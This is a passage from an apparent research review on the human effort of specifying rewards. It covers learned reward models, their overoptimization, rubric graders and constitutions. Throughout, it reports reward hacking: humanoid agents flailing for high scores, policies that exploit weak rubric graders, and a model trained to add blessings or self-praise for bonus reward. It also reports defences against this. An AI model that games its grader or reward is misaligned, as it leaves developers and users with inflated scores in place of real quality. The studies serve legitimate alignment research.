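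These searches save expert time, probably a lot of it, although the paper doesn't measure how many hours of human work they replace. In most of the methods, each search trains 40 agents without anyone having to watch and adjust weights. Training an agent on each reward also shows what behavior it leads to, so the search can discard a reward that favors standing at the water all day, provided the score used to choose between rewards is right.

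The model's revisions don't seem to bring its rewards closer to the benchmark's own, though. The researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the task's hand-written reward, after removing differences due to potential-based hints. On the Meta-World set, where a robot arm manipulates objects, this distance rose slightly over five rounds for every method they checked, even though the agents got better. As with the human practitioners, a reward that trains a good agent isn't necessarily a good statement of the goal, so reading the final program may not reveal much about what the agent will do.

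To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two authors watched 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the agent had completed the task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which they called naturalness. On Meta-World, their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, the correlation was only 0.26.

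Raters assessed 67 humanoid agents, nine of which earned more than 75 percent of the available score on the reference reward, the hand-written one supplied with the task. All nine flailed their way forwards, and the raters judged them unnatural.

The benchmark's reward was at fault as well as the language model, because it left out most of what people mean by walking. The researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place, and both earned a comparable score. Methods that select by such a score save the engineer the work of tuning, but they don't correct for anything the benchmark's designers left out.

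Methods that use a model as the judge avoid that score, but the model's judgments have their own flaws. When an agent did badly, Claude's ratings were about as close to the benchmark's scores as human ratings were, but when an agent did well, the average gap from the benchmark was about 0.42 for Claude and 0.23 for people. Claude also scored some clips in which the part that mattered wasn't visible. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves.

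The ratings came from only two people, both of whom helped write the paper, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Naturalness also isn't always part of the intended objective. Somebody who only wants a robot to cross a room quickly may not care whether it moves naturally.

But one case is a clear failure rather than a matter of taste. In a task where a robot arm scratches a patient's itch, an agent that scored well on the reference reward pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The same agent did badly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences. That reward already covered at least part of what was missing, but the search used the reference reward.

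## Does a learned reward model hold up when it is optimised?

A reward model saves labour only if its scores remain a good guide to answer quality once training pushes them up. It saves less if people have to find and correct answers that it overrates.

### The rise and fall of true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how badly learned reward models fail when they are optimised. Human labels were too expensive to collect in the quantities needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised a language model against each one, and scored the results with the gold model.

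They optimised by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and by *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to each prompt. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from the starting policy by the *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under the new policy than under the old one. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9.

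The small model's score kept rising as optimisation went on, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the change in gold score is roughly

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α sets the initial climb and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors take over. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, and by d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

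Answer quality eventually falls as optimisation continues, and "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of this fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

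Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't prevent the fall in true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. According to Wang and colleagues, the decline can start before the first pass through the data is complete.

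### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The improvement over the starting policy grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting policy. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit.

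In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers relevant. Somebody chooses M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which prompt will come up. The most that any policy can then gain on average is

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

with natural logarithms.

The limit from K holds because a policy that ignores the comparisons scores μ on average, and it can do better only by shifting probability towards good answers, which increases its divergence. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the divergence is about log n, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so a divergence of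 K allows a search through roughly eᴷ answers.

The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the others are worth μ on average. Even perfect use of the data can do no better than picking the best of those 2pM answers, whose expected lead over the mean is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

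Suppose p = 1 and K is large enough not to matter. The ceiling on improvement is then σ√(2 log 2,001), or about 3.9σ, with 1,000 comparisons, and about 5.4σ with 1,000,000. This thousandfold increase in data raises the ceiling by about 38 percent, and another thousandfold increase, to a billion comparisons, would raise it by only a further 21 percent or so. At the pace of the backflip judgements, the first thousand comparisons take little more than an hour and a million take over 1,100 hours.

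The 38 percent increase depends on every comparison being relevant to every prompt. If only one comparison in 1,000 is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.001), going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the ceiling from about 1.5σ to 3.9σ, a much larger increase.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They tested each model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest size, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. √log M also fitted best for the two larger sizes when the labels contained no noise. It still fitted well when random noise reversed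 about a third of the labels.

The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore good, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. The model treats rewards as independent, which rules out learning about one answer from another, as the theorem by Marklund and colleagues does for outcomes. But the reason for training a reward model is to generalise in this way, and a network that does it well could in principle beat the ceiling. The fitted curves had a free slope and intercept, so the experiments tested the shape of the growth but not the ceiling itself. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges and with actual policy training to future work.

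### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a check can guarantee. They call it *error–regret mismatch* when a reward model has a low average error on its data distribution but produces a policy with high regret.

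If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret. However, the required error depends on how rare the rarest case in the data is, and in realistic tasks some cases are extremely rare. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The reward model's training data includes plenty of harmful answers, but hardly any with a cat emoji in place of every space.

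Suppose answers in a certain style make up one in a million of the training examples, and the reward model overrates them by 10 points. This adds only 0.00001 to the average error, which is too little for any ordinary test to detect, but a policy that discovers the style gains 10 points each time it uses it. So for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

Collecting more examples of a rare style of harmful answer leaves a smaller share of the data for other styles. If there are a thousand styles, at least one makes up no more than a thousandth of the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that with enough separate ways to behave badly, no data distribution is safe. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't remove the problem in general.

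These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with a low test error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) provides some reassurance. It analyses *policy gradient* methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its current probability multiplied by its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. Reward errors on very improbable answers therefore have almost no effect at first.

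This is compatible with the cat emoji example, because Fluri and colleagues assume that the policy becomes fully optimal for the learned reward. In the theorem by Shang and colleagues, errors about an answer stay harmless only if the answer's probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an exploit that doesn't matter in a short run may matter if training continues.

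Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.6 half the time, an excellent answer worth 1 one time in a hundred, and otherwise answers worth nothing, for an average reward of 0.31. Training reinforces each answer in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That product is 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007, for the excellent one, so training mostly reinforces the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as 0, the average falls to 0.01. The product becomes −0.005 for the mediocre answer and about 0.01 for the excellent one, so training now favours the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that without such an error, a mediocre answer can stall training for an arbitrarily long time.

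Optimising an imperfect reward model does not always make answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the simplest case, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour bad answers that the model being trained can learn to give.

This may partly explain why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges gave a verdict immediately and others reasoned first. A larger model, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, supplied the judges' training labels and rated the final policies. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the policies trained by the immediate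 judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. A reasoning judge that was 79.2 percent accurate also trained a better policy than a later version of itself that was 82.3 percent accurate.

Reasoning isn't necessarily the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The final ratings are also open to doubt. In one of the higher-rated runs, 94 percent of the stories shared the same opening line. A different language model preferred stories from the policies trained with the immediate judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. To find out whether a reward model works, a developer therefore has to train a policy on it and have someone read the output, which takes more effort than running an accuracy test.

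### What unlimited data leaves open

Some uncertainty about the reward remains however much data people provide. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what that uncertainty is for different kinds of data.

Suppose somebody prefers outcome C to B and B to A, and never makes a mistake when choosing. Their choices fit values of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, but they fit 0, 1 and 10 equally well. An agent then chooses between B for certain and a gamble with a 30 percent chance of C and a 70 percent chance of A. B is worth 1 under both sets of values. The gamble is worth 0.6 under the first set, so the agent takes B, but 3 under the second, so the agent gambles. If people make random mistakes, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate how strong their preferences are, but the estimates are only as accurate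 as its assumption about those mistakes.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from how a person acts instead of from comparisons, which leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined. Potential-based hints never change which policy is best, so the best behaviour is the same whether or not a person's reward includes them. Often this ambiguity doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues point out that it is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

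It can become harmful when the reward is used under different conditions. In the earlier example, an agent moves from s0 to s1 and then to a goal worth 1. Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 demonstrates this. Their behaviour fits the plain reward and the same reward plus hints from a potential of −0.5 for s1 equally well. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent heads for the goal under either reward. But with 0.99 and the second reward, the agent loses 0.45 by entering s1 and gains 0.5 by going back, which is discounted to 0.495. Each lap therefore earns 0.045. Looping forever is worth about 2.26 and reaching the goal about 1.04, so the agent never goes to the goal.

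A smaller change in the discount factor can do the same damage if the potential is larger. With a discount factor of 0.91, a potential of −20 is enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If nothing restricts the possible rewards in advance, assuming a slightly wrong discount factor for the person, or a slightly wrong model of what their actions do, can produce an inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. A wrong assumption about how randomly the person acts does not cause this harm in the standard models.

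Mistaken assumptions about how people think or what they can choose also cause errors in the inferred reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to the reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see the one at the top. A system that assumes they can see both will conclude that the top one isn't much better. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper picks a packet of peanuts. A robot that is wrong about what else the shopper could have picked will misread the choice, and in extreme cases such a mistake pushes its estimate towards the opposite of the true reward.

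Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too construct a tiny bias that causes a huge error, but only by distorting exactly the actions that appear in the data. They then prove that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, provided the person's choices respond to rewards in a suitably smooth way. In their experiments, which included human demonstrations in Lunar Lander, small modelling errors also led to small reward errors.

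Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown that this condition usually holds, and that distance between parameters is a poor measure. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing which policies are better, while flipping the sign of very small rewards barely moves them but reverses the ranking. Both points leave the guarantee weak, but Skalse and Abate's own results are also worst cases, and cover rewards that no real person is likely to have. Better models of human behaviour probably improve the inferred reward in practice, but building them is specialist work that counts towards the specification burden.

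### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did, and train a new reward model on them. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same distance d into k such rounds should add βd log k to the final true reward, so each doubling of k adds the same amount.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds on a small language model, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. For most versions of the method the gains flattened after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked much better than the alternatives, but it makes each round of training longer than the last. The added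 work for people is probably the larger burden, since they have to supply new comparisons every round.

*Ensembles* add computation instead. Developers train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that if one model scores a bad answer too highly, the others won't. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining the scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest one. Suppose three models score an exploit at 12, 2 and 1, and a good answer at 5, 5 and 4. The exploit wins on the average, 5 to about 4.7, but loses on the lowest score, 1 to 4. Wolf and colleagues note that plain averaging had brought only limited improvement. An ensemble needs no extra judgements from people, but it can't correct an error that all its members have learned from the same labels.

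Developers can also limit how far the policy moves. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on divergence worked like stopping early and didn't raise the true reward available at any given distance. A limit that is too tight can also prevent improvement. When Raychev and colleagues made the penalty fifty times weaker, the peak rating of their stories rose from 357 to 1,122 on a chess-style scale. Aouad and colleagues suggest increasing the permitted divergence in proportion to log(pM), but p is an idealised quantity that developers would have to estimate.

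In these experiments the researchers can see the peak because they have a gold model. A developer working with real people has to find it by asking trustworthy judges to assess the policy at intervals, and stopping the optimisation when their ratings fall. That takes far fewer judgements than scoring every answer by hand, so much of the original reduction in work should remain when people can assess the results easily. Less of it remains when the assessment needs experts, or when the harmful behaviour is too rare to turn up in a sample.

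When annotators share a preference for answers that only look right, none of these remedies corrects it, and the annotators' ratings won't fall when the policy starts to exploit it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this gap between labels and what people want. Other experiments that treat a gold model's outputs as the truth also leave it out, so they probably understate how much checking a developer has to do.

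## Does a rubric reduce the work once its grader is counted?

A learned reward model may share its annotators' blind spots, and nobody can read the network to find out which ones. A rubric's standards are written down, so a reader can notice, for example, that no criterion covers whether the answer is true. But somebody has to write the criteria, and somebody has to decide whether each answer meets them. In training, a language model usually does the deciding, so the specification burden includes choosing, checking and paying for that grader.

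### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn a grader's verdicts into a reward with a weighted sum:

R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader decides the criterion holds and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over criteria with positive weights, which describe things a good answer does, and Σ₋ sums over those with negative weights, which describe things it should avoid. The reward runs from 0 to 1.

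Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old's fever, and a rubric gives 5 points for saying that the baby needs medical care today, 3 for stating that a fever starts at 38°C, 2 for explaining how to take the temperature, and −5 for recommending aspirin. An answer that urges care today, explains how to take the temperature and doesn't mention aspirin earns (5 + 2 + 5)/15 = 0.8. A blank answer earns 5/15, or 0.33, for not recommending aspirin.

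Training reinforces answers that score above average, so a single wrong verdict can change which answer it favours. If the grader mistakenly credits the first answer with giving the 38°C threshold, its reward rises to 1. That is higher than the 0.87 for an answer that does give the threshold but doesn't explain how to take the temperature.

People couldn't do this grading. In one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model wrote about a million answers, and the rubrics averaged about 26 criteria. At one second per verdict, a person would need over 7,000 hours to grade them.

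### Writing the criteria

Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations between people and chatbots. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) cite HealthBench in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* as a forerunner of their own work at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-written training data. They explain how to write criteria that are fit for training.

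The experts first read several models' answers and explain in their own words what the user wants and why. If someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish economics article, criteria based only on the literal request would reward beginner vocabulary lists. Each expert then writes the criteria with a reference answer available, and a second expert reviews them.

The criteria also have to suit the grader. The expert grades an answer by hand and checks that the grader agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips and checks that the grader's verdict flips too. One criterion, which required a poem to avoid alliteration, failed because the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration, so the criterion's author had to define poetic alliteration. A human examiner would hardly have needed that definition, so the extra work comes from using a model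 as the grader.

The time it takes to write a rubric varies widely. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes and about $29.50 each. The professionals who wrote *ProfBench* (2025) spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included writing the question and grading three answers to it. Reviewers still marked 41.4 percent of their criteria as needing improvement. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked on each of 872 items, which cost about $154,000 in total, or $177 per item.

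The work may still be worthwhile. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria. On new prompts, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent, almost level with an untrained model about 60 times its size. It also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two benchmarks that other teams wrote. Each rubric covers a single prompt, but some of what the model learns from it carries over to prompts that have no rubric, so the work that goes into each rubric benefits more than one prompt. These results come from one training run, and the researchers looked for reward hacking mainly by reading a sample of the answers.

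### How far experts agree on a verdict

If two experts read the same criterion and the same answer and disagree, the criterion hasn't fully conveyed what its author wanted. Some criteria produce high agreement. Annotators checking research reports for *DRBench Pro* (2026) reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.841 (1 is complete agreement, 0 is what chance would produce) over 3,695 verdicts. They were told to count a criterion as satisfied only if the report stated the required knowledge or clearly paraphrased it.

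Medical criteria seem to leave more to judgement. On HealthBench, physicians agree with one another at a macro-F1 of 0.681. This score runs from 0 to 1 and weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. A coin toss would score about 0.5 at best. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) replicates an earlier finding that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more, at 0.707, than they agree with each other.

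GPT-4.1 could agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than a physician. Suppose each physician departs from the majority view on a random fifth of criteria. Two physicians would then agree on 68 percent of criteria (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a grader that always gave the majority view would agree with each of them on 80 percent. That grader would also repeat every mistake that most physicians make.

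It is also unclear how better wording would settle the disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) tested whether particular physicians or criteria were responsible, but 81.8 percent of the variation remained unexplained. In 94.1 percent of cases, only two physicians had given a verdict, so most disagreements were one against one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that compares two groups of physicians, suggests that one difficulty is judging answers that sound plausible overall but leave important details implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency.

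### What a weak grader lets through

A grader's mistakes matter more once a model trains against them. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Their reference was a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first compared candidate graders' verdicts on the untrained model's answers with the panel's majority verdict. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

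| Grader | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, and kept all other training settings the same. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria the grader had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

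With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. By the end, the panel unanimously rejected most of what the grader credited as new progress. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader much as the smaller model had.

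The weak grader helped somewhat, as the panel's own score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 before slipping to 0.36. With the weak grader, HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then lost about a fifth of that gain, a familiar pattern with learned reward models. With the strong grader, they reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

An ordinary accuracy check would have given little warning. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had graded, the weak grader's macro-F1 was 0.763 and the strong grader's was 0.802, about the same as the panel members'. Yet training against the weak grader produced about seven times as many wrongly credited criteria as training against the strong one. As with learned reward models, a modest difference in error rate made the grader much easier to exploit.

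Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited cases by the kind of mistake. In 36.0 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer gave only some of them, such as the 38°C threshold without the required explanation of why it matters at this age. In 34.6 percent, the grader credited the answer with something it didn't say. It might take "keep an eye on him" as advice to see a doctor if the baby gets worse. In the remaining 29.4 percent, the answer was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim.

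These proportions hardly varied between graders, subjects or stages of training, so the better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. The graders already had instructions to reject a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting compound criteria into smaller ones should help with the first kind of mistake, but Mehta and colleagues warn that splitting them too far can reward confidently wrong answers that superficially resemble right ones.

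### Gaps that a better grader can't fill

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the answers from the strong-grader medical run were better overall. The three panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when judging without it.

The judges without the rubric rated the trained model higher only for completeness, which rose from 4.56 to 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 7. Factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. The answers also nearly tripled in length.

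The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria for the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or clear formatting, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6 percent. An extra sentence may therefore earn credit and will rarely lose any, even if it is false. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for the others fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer whatever the details of the case.

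It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than to list all the ways an answer can mislead. The owner of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump had the same trouble listing the ways his wish could go wrong, and writing it as a checklist wouldn't have helped.

Physicians seem to write rubrics somewhat better than the language models that wrote these training rubrics. About 30 percent of the physician-written HealthBench criteria used in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to avoid. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their comparison on HealthBench questions, judges with and without the rubric agreed 58.5 percent of the time, up from 27.8 percent, and the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The more balanced criteria may explain some of the difference, but the questions also changed.

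HealthBench also has gaps, and whether a rubric catches a false statement can depend on which grader applies it. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three models used the HealthBench criteria to grade original answers and versions with planted errors. For 8.8 percent of pairs, one model scored the original higher, another scored the altered version higher, and the third scored them the same.

The finding that training made the answers worse calls for caution. The judges without the rubric were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it is itself a small rubric that favours the original model. The judges were also language models rather than physicians. Each setting had only one training run, and the researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics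 to confirm that presence criteria caused the decline.

### Letting a model write the rubric

The training rubrics in these experiments came from language models, which can write them for almost nothing. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, OpenAI's o3 wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or about 2 cents each, compared with $29.50 for each rubric written by clinicians. According to the paper, the rankings of the tested systems based on o3's rubrics agreed with those based on the clinicians' rubrics.

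*RubricBench* (2026) is less encouraging. The model DeepSeek-v3.2 judged answers correctly 38.8 percent of the time with no rubric and 57.8 percent with one it had written. Judges were about 26 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with self-written ones, and this gap was much the same for small judges and the strongest reasoning models. This suggests that stronger models apply criteria better but aren't much better at thinking of the right ones.

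Both results can be true, because a rubric may rank whole systems correctly on average while misjudging many individual answers. Training depends on the individual judgments, so a developer who has checked only the rankings doesn't know whether a generated rubric is good enough to train on.

*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated rubrics capture a question's general intent but miss the fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria that human authors include. Showing the generator human rubrics for similar questions, or training it on human rubrics, makes its output more like what humans write. Experts still write criteria, but each rubric they write helps with many questions.

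### Making rubrics harder to exploit

The precaution that takes the least effort is to stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score, whereas the weak graders' own scores didn't show when to stop. This check needs neither a panel nor people, but it only measures how well the answers satisfy the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

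In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a grader to study how models discover them. In their test environment, CHERRL, an answer scores an extra 0.5 if it has an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a fixed format or praise of itself. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. On health questions, it started exploiting blessings after 68 steps and self-praise after 460. Features that tended to appear in good answers anyway spread first, probably because ordinary training was already reinforcing them.

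The damage could be severe. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, but only 36.1 after learning to praise itself. An AI agent that read the training logs, without access to the separate bonus, found the start of the hacking in all six runs, to within 20 steps on average. The agent doesn't propose a fix, so somebody still has to change the reward. Real graders also have several overlapping flaws, which may be harder to spot than one large planted flaw.

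In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to prevent the hacking by ignoring a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They grade all the answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, so the rewards remain comparable. An answer that opens with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised" then benefits only when that criterion is counted.

Their mathematical argument concerns how much noise this adds. If f is the fraction dropped and each criterion drops out independently, the variance of an answer's lead over the others is

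f(1 − f) × Σ (lead on criterion k)²

With f = 0.5, an answer that leads by 4 on one criterion has an average lead of 2 and a variance of 4. An answer that leads by 1 on each of four criteria has the same average lead but a variance of 1. Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

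In the experiments, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked answers from a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.1 with half the criteria dropped and 28.2 with all of them on the hardest part of HealthBench, and 57.4 and 50.4 respectively on a science benchmark. Peak scores were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from it. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. In a test on the medical data, dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

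Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5 percent of the time. Dropping or keeping them as a block raises this to 50 percent, and doing so improved results for every model size in both subjects. None of this requires more work from the people who write the rubric, but dropout can't add criteria they left out.

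Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for the gaps before training starts. In their system, one language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, if the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, this model can add that Paris is in Asia. A second model confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A third revises the rubric to catch it, and a fourth checks that the revision hasn't spoiled the other criteria. The cycle runs up to seven times.

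On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.09 percent of the time, against 70.11 percent for the original rubrics. The number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy was only 71.69 percent, probably because some of the repairs penalised good answers. The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics from several methods and compared them on five measures. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons.

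This seems to reduce human work, because computation replaces some of the expert review that Mehta and colleagues describe. That computation takes many model calls per rubric, but it runs only once, before training. The evidence that the system prevents reward hacking is indirect, because the researchers measured the final models' quality and didn't track wrongly credited criteria during training. The system can also repair only the flaws that its judge detects. If the judge and the attacker make the same medical error, the criterion that would expose it will be missing until a physician reads the answers.

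## Does a constitution settle hard cases or leave them to an interpreter?

Rubric writers usually know which question the answer will address, but constitution writers have to prepare for conversations that nobody has had yet, so they can't list what a good answer contains. They state principles, explain them, and rely on a reader to work out what follows in each case. In training, that reader is nearly always a language model, so the specification burden includes making sure that the model interprets the document as intended.

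These documents have grown longer. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used a constitution of 16 short principles. The current one for Anthropic's models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026) by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, has more than 20,000 words, according to Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models among its authors, so models now help write the text as well as interpret it.

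### From a text to behaviour

In the original method, *constitutional AI*, the model did most of the interpreting. Bai and colleagues had it answer harmful requests, criticise each answer using a randomly chosen principle from the constitution, and write a better answer. Training on the rewritten answers produced a more careful model. In the next stage, a model read pairs of answers alongside a principle and chose the better of each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, much as is done with human choices, and used it for reinforcement learning.

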